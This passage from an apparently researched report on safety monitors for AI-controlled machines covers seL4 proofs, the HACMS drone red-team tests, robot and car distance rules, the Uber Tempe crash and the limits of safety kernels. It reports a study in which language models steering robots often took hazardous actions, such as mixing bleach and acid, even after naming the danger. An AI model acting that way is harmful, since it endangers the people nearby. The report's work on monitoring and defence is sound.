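seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. It leaves out file systems, networking and device drivers, which run on top of it as ordinary programs. Heiser, one of its creators, reports that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel twice as large would take about four times the work.

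The team finished its first proof in July 2009. It took 200,000 lines of proof to cover 8,500 lines of C. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put the effort at 11 person-years, plus nine for reusable tools, against two to design and write the kernel. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. They establish several properties:

- **Functional correctness.** The C code does only what the specification allows. This rules out crashes and memory errors in the code that the proof covers.
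- **Integrity.** A program can change only the data that its access rights allow, whatever it does.
- **Confidentiality.** A program can't learn about another program's data without permission.
- **Binary correctness.** The machine code behaves as the C code does, which takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base.

Integrity matters most for a safety monitor because a controller that can rewrite the monitor's speed limit defeats the monitor, whereas reading the limit does little harm.

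Each proof applies only to particular processors and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Proofcraft's 2026 results, and the list of verified compilations in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hosting virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
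| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

A designer therefore can't yet get both flexible time budgets and the integrity proof in one version of seL4. The versions with the proof offer only cruder control over processor time.

### The HACMS experiments

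DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. Its two aircraft were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 32 feet long that can also carry pilots. Each ended up with a flight computer, which kept it stable, and a mission computer, which handled the radio link, the route and a camera.

Draper Laboratory led a *red team*, a group of professionals who attack a system to test it. The team had the source code, the design documents and up to six weeks for each assessment. At the start, it took over the quadcopter in flight. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team also compromised the Little Bird within an hour.

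According to DARPA's *HACMS*, researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software, largely in Ivory, a language that prevents many memory errors. They also proved that the aircraft would reject any command without valid credentials, and that any valid command it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The second result is a liveness property, which engineers can prove in advance but a monitor could not have enforced in flight.

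Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird and kept more of the old code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the steps in simplified form:

1. They put the whole mission program, together with its Linux operating system, into a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer running on seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the program between several virtual machines and allowed only the necessary messages between them.
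3. They rewrote the most critical parts, including the radio link, as small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities.

| Test | What the red team could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter after the first phase | Remote attacks | No way in |
| Both aircraft after the second phase | Full administrator rights in the Linux partition | No escape from the partition and no effect on flight |
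| Quadcopter in flight | The same partition | Camera application destroyed, flight unaffected |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected maintenance device | Some subsystems compromised, route completed without the safety pilot touching the controls |

In the last phase, both aircraft also received a monitor that enforces a geofence by overriding other commands. Fisher and colleagues report that the Little Bird's version had a proof of functional correctness and that seL4 protected it from tampering. Malicious software in the camera or introduced by a maintenance worker could not take the helicopter out of its permitted zone.

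This is the closest HACMS came to a monitored AI controller. Isolating the camera software was enough because it didn't need to fly the aircraft. An AI controller has to send steering commands, and a kernel can't distinguish good commands from bad ones. It can only ensure that every command reaches the monitor.

### How much of the aircraft the proofs covered

DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition overstates what the team had proved at the time. The quadcopter's mission computer ran Linux in a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm chip. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, published after the flights, lists only a proof of functional correctness for seL4 when it hosts virtual machines on such chips. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, and the article lists no current proof for x86. If Boeing kept that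 processor, the helicopter's isolation depended on tests and on seL4's similarity to the verified version.

The evidence for most of the other software was weaker than for the kernel. Ivory prevents memory errors, but a program written in it can still compute the wrong route. There was no proof for most of the tool that assembled the final software, or for VxWorks, the commercial operating system on the Little Bird's flight computer. The team also had only an informal argument that the separate proofs made the whole aircraft secure.

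The red team found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed, according to its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. In *The Fracture Project* (2017), Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, credits the builders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but adds that "vulnerabilities in these systems remained at the end of the program". The two statements are compatible because the first covers only the verified components, while the second is about the aircraft as a whole.

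In 1972, when nobody could completely analyse the systems under attack, Anderson gave little weight to failed attacks. The HACMS tests deserve more weight because they supplemented proofs, and checked whether the builders had overlooked an assumption, which the proofs could not do. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone that used seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

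### Where the assumptions could fail

The first proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches (small, fast memories inside the processor) and the hardware were correct (Klein, 2009). Binary proofs have since removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the other items, along with devices that access memory directly and leaks through timing.

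In July 2026, the assumption about caches turned out to be false on 32-bit Arm. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a cache operation that could crash the kernel in every earlier version, including verified ones. A kernel crash also stops the monitor. Only a program with particular access rights could trigger the crash, and the two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give programs those rights. The developers then audited code that the proofs don't cover. Version 17 fixes the flaws they found, including those Anthropic had reported.

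Cameras, network chips and graphics chips often use direct memory access, which means they write to memory without going through the processor, so the processor's address tables don't restrict them. AI controllers usually run on such a chip, and a controller that can tell the chip where to write may be able to overwrite the monitor. Many processors have an *IOMMU*, a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, and engineers can use it with seL4. However, none of the verified configurations includes it, so engineers must establish by other means that it works and is set up correctly. They can also put a small trusted driver in charge of the device, but they must then verify the driver.

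Programs that share a cache affect each other's speed, so one program can learn about another by timing its own work. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover such leaks. A proposed remedy, *time protection*, keeps one program's use of the cache and similar hardware from affecting another's timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), a talk given in June 2026, describes work to add time protection to the proofs, assuming the processor provides suitable operations. The proof was still unfinished then, and the talk set out the remaining work.

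**Multicore processors.** The proofs cover only one processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to chips on which each core runs its own copy of seL4, but the cores would still compete for shared memory. Suppose a monitor takes 1 millisecond when it runs alone and spends half of that waiting for memory. If a neural network on another core makes each wait four times as long, the monitor takes 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 milliseconds. It will miss a 2-millisecond deadline, even though its code and time slot are unchanged. American and European aviation guidance therefore asks developers to identify these forms of interference and limit their effects. The simplest solution is to switch off the other cores, but that leaves most of the chip unused.

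A timing guarantee also needs an upper limit on how long the kernel can take. Researchers once calculated this limit for an Arm processor, but the analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing its instruction timings. Heiser's group has now redone the analysis for open RISC-V designs.

At start-up, about 1,200 lines of code run before the kernel reaches the state where the proofs begin. Researchers proved an earlier version of this code correct down to a detailed model, but no current configuration includes that proof. A second program then assigns access rights. If it mistakenly gave the controller direct access to the motors, the kernel would enforce that arrangement. The 32-bit Arm version has a proof about how access rights are assigned, and Proofcraft has started one for 64-bit Arm.

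A design error in the processor or a cosmic ray that flips a bit can invalidate any of these results. Lockstep cores catch many random faults, but not design errors that the cores share.

### A separate chip or a verified partition

A monitor on its own microcontroller avoids most of these problems. It shares no memory, cache or processor time with the controller, and this isolation is easy to explain because it is visible on the circuit board. If the monitor also has its own power supply, it keeps working when the main computer fails.

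But the two chips have to communicate, and an attacker can use that connection to get from one to the other. The original Little Bird had separate flight and mission computers, yet DARPA reports that the red team moved easily from the mission computer to the flight computer. In the final design, the flight computer still ran VxWorks. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, now running seL4, stood between it and the outside world. A separate monitor should therefore accept only a few simple messages and never let the main computer update its software.

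A separate chip adds to the cost of every machine. If a microcontroller costs $5, a carmaker pays $5 million to put one in a million cars, before wiring and testing. seL4 is free, and others have already paid for the proofs. The main cost is expertise. Heiser says that most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 are starting to reduce the need for such help. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, and Collins Aerospace (2025) has integrated it into mission software for autonomous aircraft.

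Proofs about the monitor itself may also become easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A new kernel would probably be harder to verify because its parts depend so heavily on one another, but a monitor is usually much smaller.

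Memory often determines which computer a monitor can run on. seL4 needs a processor with address tables, which most microcontrollers lack. The quadcopter's flight computer, for example, ran eChronos, a smaller verified operating system for simple chips. A monitor that needs a terrain map or a 2-gigabyte collision-avoidance table has to run on a larger computer, because neither fits on a microcontroller.

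For a rule as simple as a torque limit, the separate chip is the stronger choice if it has its own sensor inputs. A monitor that needs a large map fits better in a verified partition. Designers can still add a microcontroller as a watchdog to trigger a simple backup action if the partition stops completing its checks. A car could brake, but a helicopter can't just cut its engine, so its microcontroller would need a second computer that can land the helicopter.

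## Robots and automated cars: safe distance and who measures it

A separate chip or a verified partition stops the controller from changing a monitor's limits, but the monitor also needs correct measurements. Industrial robots and automated cars can use nearly the same check as the wall monitor in the first section, which requires enough room to stop. In a factory, the distance usually comes from a sensor that detects anything in its path and is simple enough to certify. On a road, most nearby objects are harmless, so a car usually needs a large learned model to identify the ones that matter, and the model's mistakes carry over to the check.

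### How far a robot must stay from a person

In *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot must stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people, gives a formula for the minimum distance, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains its terms. Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and stops 0.4 seconds later.

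| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's approach until the arm stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s | 0.80 m |
| Arm's movement before it reacts | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm's movement while braking | 1² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| Allowance for the sensors | Example value | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.30 m |

The sensor allowance covers how far a hand can reach into the sensing area before the sensor detects it, plus errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Engineers assume a standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when nothing measures the person's speed. A worker running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the same half-second and could reach the arm before it stops.

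A monitor can also calculate the highest safe speed from the distance to the worker. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the formula, which needs only one square root. With the worker 0.8 metres away, the arm in the example may move at up to 0.52 metres per second, and at 0.36 metres it must stand still. The arm can therefore slow down gradually as the worker approaches. Other rules allow contact but limit its force and pressure.

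Published safe distances vary with the equipment. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second and monitored by cameras. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres, excluding most of the sensor allowance, for an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 0.1 seconds and 50 millimetres. The second example also lists a top speed of 5 metres per second, which is inconsistent with its stopping distance, because an arm that brakes steadily from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 250 millimetres. To stop within 50 millimetres in that time, it could move at no more than about 1 metre per second.

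### Sensors that react to anything

A *light curtain* is a row of light beams that stops the robot when something interrupts one of them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that industrial sites usually enclose the robot's workspace with one. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Neither device has to recognise a person, so a dropped box will also stop the robot, which loses some production time but hurts nobody. Because the task is simple, engineers can test these sensors thoroughly, and manufacturers sell versions certified for safety functions.

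The standard for placing a light curtain, ISO 13855, uses a shorter formula, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out:

distance = approach speed × total stopping time + 8 × (*d* − 14 mm)

Here *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a walking person, a stopping time of 0.5 seconds and a *d* of 30 millimetres, the distance is 800 + 128 = 928 millimetres. The formula has no term for the robot's movement, because an arm bolted to the floor can't reach past a known boundary.

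A humanoid robot can walk towards the curtain, and it may fall over if someone cuts its power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that the robot's stopping time depends on its gait and on uncertified balancing software. The study therefore restricts where and how fast the robot may walk, and uses the longest stopping time measured. It doesn't claim certification for the complete robot.

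Robots can work closer to people when a system tracks those people continuously. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that let a robot keep moving with a person about 0.2 metres away, and resume after a stop once the person steps back. However, the monitor can't protect someone the tracking has missed.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

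Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, applied a similar distance check to traffic. They worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, and called their rules *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). A car that follows another needs less room than a car that approaches a wall, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop. RSS subtracts that distance from the wall monitor's formula:

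*d* ≥ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*c*

The new letters are *w*, the front car's speed, and *c*, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 5. If the front car brakes at no more than 8, the gap must be at least 15 + 0.4 + 99.2 − 56.3 = 58.3 metres, or 1.9 seconds of travel at the initial speed.

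If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 11 fewer metres, and the rear car hits it at nearly 11 metres per second. A higher value of *c* would prevent this but lengthen the gap. To allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, the rear car would have to stay 115 metres back, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

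The calculation suits small hardware. A car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result, so 20 vehicles need only 20 short calculations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision, but a car boxed in on a motorway still can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS also lets a car rely on what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call reasonable assumptions, such as that no hidden pedestrian will jump out from behind a parked car. Without that assumption, the car could hardly drive down a residential street, but with it, the car may still hit a child who does run out.

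The proofs take the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing error: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, measuring an object's position or speed inaccurately, and misinterpreting an object. A position error of 5 metres can make a stopped car 150 metres ahead appear to be in the lane when it is on the roadside. A car approaching at 30 metres per second should carry on if the stopped car is on the roadside, but brake at 3 metres per second squared if it is in the lane.

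Like aircraft developers, carmakers can't prove a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours by testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that doing so would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the planning software. For sensing, they propose at least two independent systems that can each detect any object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. If each system misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 100,000, and the misses are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. As with the reactor channels, the real rate of joint failure is far higher if one fault can affect both systems.

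### The 2018 crash in Tempe

An Uber test car had several kinds of sensor, but their data passed through the same faulty software. On 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor failures. But the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

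| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
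| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

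The car had plenty of room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. At the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in 29 metres.

A monitor that braked for any solid object in the lane, without classifying it, would have had much less time. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. This would have left a third of a second for the monitor and brakes to respond. Such a monitor would also brake for drifting plastic bags and false radar echoes, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Predicting where people will go gives a car more time, but it depends on the kind of software that failed in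 Tempe.

Uber's engineers were also worried about false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave no warning at the start of the delay. The F-16's ground-collision system also delayed intervention, but only while a recovery could still succeed. Uber's delay began when avoiding the crash already required harder braking than the software allowed. If the crash still looked unavoidable after the delay, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

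Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 miles per hour, ignoring the time brakes need to build up force. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

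### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake module also had no rule for which command to prioritize if both systems sent one. A monitor needs a rule that gives its braking command priority over the controller's.

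Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 variations, slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. Still, the NTSB found that switching off the system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

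After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving and removed the ban on full braking when a collision was unavoidable. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The earlier braking would come from better perception, so the claim's reliability depends on how well that perception was tested.

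### Robots steered by language and vision models

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Others use a general language model that can interpret images and choose actions such as "pick" or "pour". A small safety controller can limit the speed and force of either kind of robot and stop it when someone comes too close, but measurements of speed, force and distance can't show whether a liquid is bleach or water.

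*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this kind of hazard with 11 tasks. In one, someone asks the robot to prepare a buffer solution from two stock bottles. Lab records show that the bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release poisonous chlorine gas when mixed. Each task has a harmless version with the same scene and instruction. In one of these, a wooden spoon replaces a knife. A monitor that measured only speed, force and distance would have almost no way to distinguish the two versions.

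Alt tested six models on the tasks in several settings. When asked in a chat what a robot should do, the models gave unsafe answers in 14 per cent of cases. When they controlled a simulated arm, they took the unsafe action in 47 per cent. In the buffer task, the number of unsafe runs rose from 4 of 60 to 19. The increase came from the three models with open weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2 to 80 per cent. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10 per cent throughout.

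Across all settings, the models pointed out the hazard before acting in 73 per cent of the unsafe runs, so recognising a danger often did not make a model stop. The simulated results come from only 11 tasks, but they are a good reason not to rely on a model's safe answers in chat to predict how it will control a robot.

A small monitor could handle the bleach example if the laboratory put an electronic tag on every bottle. The monitor could look up the two tagged chemicals in a table of allowed and forbidden pairs, and block the pour if the pair is forbidden. For 500 chemicals, the table needs one bit for each of 124,750 pairs, or about 16 kilobytes. The monitor would still miss an untagged beaker or a bottle refilled with the wrong liquid.

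Most homes have no such labels, and the rules are harder to list. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls these common-sense constraints *semantic safety* and notes that they are harder to infer from geometry alone. *HazardArena* (2026) lists tasks such as pouring water on a laptop and pushing a fork into a power strip. It also lists pouring acid into water, but chemistry students learn to do exactly that because pouring water into acid is more dangerous, so even people who write safety tests can disagree about the right rule.

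### Letting a model choose the rule

Some researchers divide the work between a large model and a small filter. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026), a vision-language model selects from a fixed list of safety functions based on the scene. If the robot is carrying a cup near a laptop, the model selects "avoid above" and names the two objects. The system then converts this output into a region that the arm should avoid. In experiments in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a filter restricted an arm differently depending on whether the arm carried a cup of water or a dry sponge.

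This makes the filter more useful, but its guarantee now depends on what the model lists. The arm may keep clear of the space above the laptop and still pour water on a power strip that the model did not list. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* also points out that even a reliable filter can't protect against a relationship or consequence that its rule leaves out.

The filters themselves can be fast. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protects an object that the robot should not touch in four steps:

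1. At the start, a vision-language model names the object, and a detector finds it in the camera images.
2. The system encloses the object in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and puts five more around the gripper, wrist and forearm.
3. A simple tracking method moves the object's ellipsoid when the object moves.
4. About 20 times a second, the filter finds the command closest to the robot's own that keeps the ellipsoids apart.

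The last step took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases on a laptop processor. Naming the object took more than a second and detecting it about half a second, so the system does both only once.

Two other projects tested filters on real robots. *CarryOn* (2026) placed an obstacle in the way of a robot that had learned its task without one. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) used a filter, or shield, that gets its distance measurements directly from lidar.

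| Test | Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation | Object disturbed | 65.6% of runs | 27.3% of runs |
| Agarwal, real arm | Arm touched the object | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |
| *CarryOn*, real robot | Finished without contact | 0 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, real robot | Collision | 27.8% of runs | 0 of 18 runs |

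The filters clearly help, but the samples are small. Even with no collisions in 18 runs, the true rate could be as high as 15 per cent. The baseline in *CarryOn* was also easy to beat, because the robot had never trained with obstacles. *CarryOn* reports that a model trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke the safety rules in 52.6 per cent of simulated runs, which suggests that training alone is a poor substitute for a filter.

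In one of Agarwal's simulated conditions, the robot disturbed the object in 46.0 per cent of runs without the filter and 22.4 per cent with it. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and movement lowered the rate only to 18.4 per cent, so perception explained a small part of the remaining failures. The filter does not cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the arm's parts will move. When it can't find a safe command, it passes on the robot's original command instead of switching to a backup action. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

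Perception can also fail in ways that an average doesn't show. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object. The lidar shield in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* avoids this problem because it works without object names. When a separate tracking device gave the robot the wrong position, the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles.

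### A robot monitor verified in Lean

Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, concentrates on proving the decision logic. The monitor is a program in Lean, a language in which people can write both programs and computer-checked proofs about them. Its inputs include the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It sorts each situation into one of four risk levels, each with its own action:

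| Risk level | Action |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Being too close, moving too fast or pressing too hard can raise the level. Rashid proved that the monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids, that it lets the robot continue unrestricted only when it has classified the situation as safe, and that it always chooses the mildest permitted action. The proofs apply directly to the Lean program, so there is no separate version that might differ from it. The program also gave the expected answers in seven example situations from an assembly task.

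These proofs cover every possible combination of inputs, but they don't show that the inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports 2 metres when a worker is 20 centimetres away, the monitor can let the robot continue without violating the proof. As with Copilot, the limits can also be wrong: an engineer could enter 0.3 metres for the arm that needs 1.3. Rashid leaves sensor input and the choice of limits outside the proof, and has not yet connected the monitor to a robot or a live sensor.

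### Standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition has one part for robots and another for complete robot installations, and it incorporates the separation and force rules from ISO/TS 15066. For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, but a car can make a bad driving decision without any such fault.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI and functional safety more generally, including both AI that performs a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples.

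The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of this regulation instead of applying separately through the EU's AI Act. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which the new requirements must apply. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

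The requirements will cover AI that serves as a safety component or whose failure could endanger people, but only in types of machine that the regulation already lists for outside assessment. AI that only improves performance or convenience is not covered. British officials expect few current machines to qualify.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cites a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects safety. A manufacturer that uses a light curtain for the same job has no AI in that safety function. It is less clear how the definition treats a learned controller behind a light curtain, because the controller's failure could endanger people if the curtain failed too.

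## What the cases share, and what no small monitor can enforce

The table compares the eight cases. It describes the Therac-25 after its refit, the F-16 with its ground-collision system and the unmanned helicopter with its geofence monitor.

| Case | Rule | Readings | Trusted parts | Backup action | Proved | Only tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | No full beam without target and filter | Turntable and magnet positions, dose per pulse | Switches, wiring, pulse circuit | Cut the beam | Nothing | Interlocks, in tests and service |
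| Engine control unit | Torque stays near the driver's request | Pedal, airflow | Level 2 code, processor, test chip, shut-off circuit | Close the throttle or cut fuel | Nothing | Reactions to faults |
| F-16 | Predicted path clears the ground | Navigation, terrain map | Map, path model, flight computer | Roll level and pull up | Nothing about the whole system | 1,670 recoveries |
| ACAS X | No near mid-air collision | Positions and speeds of both aircraft | Table, lookup code, sensors, compliant pilot | Advise a climb, descent or turn | Where vertical advisories are safe, in a model | Collision rate, in simulation |
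| Copilot | Whatever the engineer specifies | The drone's sensors | Specification, C compiler, alarm handlers | None included; it raises an alarm | C code matches the specification | Timing |
| HARDENS | Trip when a reading passes its set point | Redundant sensor channels | Set points, proof tools, physical chip | Shut down the reactor | Critical C code, one processor core | Three-core chip |
| seL4 helicopter | Stay inside the permitted zone | Position | Kernel, monitor, start-up code, processor | Override the route | Monitor code; kernel code in some configurations | Isolation across the whole aircraft |
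| Robots and cars | Keep enough room to stop | Light curtain, laser scanner or learned perception | Sensors, braking figures, brakes | Slow down or stop | Distance rules, decision logic | Perception |

Nearly all of these rules set limits on a few measured quantities, which a small program can check. None of the monitors checks whether a command is a good idea.

The proofs all cover logic, but not the sensors or the machinery that carries out the backup action, because a proof about a brake is really about a model of the brake. The designs with the longest service records also tend to have the least proof. Auto GCAS, which has saved pilots' lives, has less proof behind it than HARDENS, which has never protected a reactor. A pull-up or a wired switch is simple enough for tests to cover well, but nobody can test every input to a processor, so proof is still useful there.

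Every rule in the table also concerns something that must not happen. None makes the controller do useful work, and computer scientists have worked out why.

### What a kernel can withhold

In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the security kernels that grew out of Anderson's study could also keep machines safe. A *safety kernel* is a small trusted program that all other software must go through to operate the machine. Rushby concluded that a kernel can rule out certain *faults of commission*, in which the system does something it shouldn't, but not *faults of omission*, in which it fails to do something it should.

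This is because a kernel can influence other software only by withholding operations. If it provides no operation that opens two valves at once, no program can open both. But it can't make a program use the operations it does provide. A kernel could make a weapon's programs run in the order ready, aim, fire, but it couldn't ensure that the second program aims well.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out Rushby's two conditions. The kernel must control every variable that the rule mentions, and the rule must hold whatever the other software does. In symbols, with *op*\* for all possible sequences of operations and *P* for the rule:

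for every σ in *op*\*, *P*(σ)

Ammann's kernel enforces four rules for a traffic light:

- Of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light.
- A red light changes only after the conflicting lights have been red for a set time.
- A yellow light stays yellow for a set time before it turns red.
- After a fault, the lights flash for a minimum period.

The proofs are short. For example, only two operations can change a red light in normal running, and neither can do so until the set time has passed, so no sequence of operations can break the second rule. In a published example program without a kernel, one light could go straight from green to red. Ammann's kernel would reject a request for that change.

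However, the kernel can't guarantee that a waiting driver ever gets a green light, because a controller that leaves every light red obeys all four rules. Ammann also left out a minimum green time, since an ambulance may need to cut a green light short and doing so endangers nobody.

A short circuit can light a green lamp while the kernel's memory records "red", which violates the condition about control. Traffic lights therefore also have a separate hardware unit that checks the signals themselves. It applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction. If an engineer specifies 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of red before the cross traffic gets green, the hardware unit accepts a delay of 5 seconds, but the kernel rejects it. Ammann recommends using both the kernel and the hardware unit.

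Other early designs came from the University of Virginia. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (1994), Wika and Knight designed a kernel to run alongside unreliable software, drawing on their work on an experimental device for brain surgery. In *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995), Wika added the university's research reactor as a second case. Wika found that a kernel could enforce a significant set of rules directly related to operating the device, and that a program could generate the kernel's source code from a specification of those rules.

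### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a more general limit. The monitor in this proof watches a program run and halts it just before it breaks a rule. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes one run, so the rule must be one that a single run can break. "Don't leak the secret" is not such a rule, because an output leaks a secret only if a different secret would have changed the output.
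2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt it, even if later steps might have put things right. An enforceable rule is therefore one that no later step can repair.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show by a definite moment.

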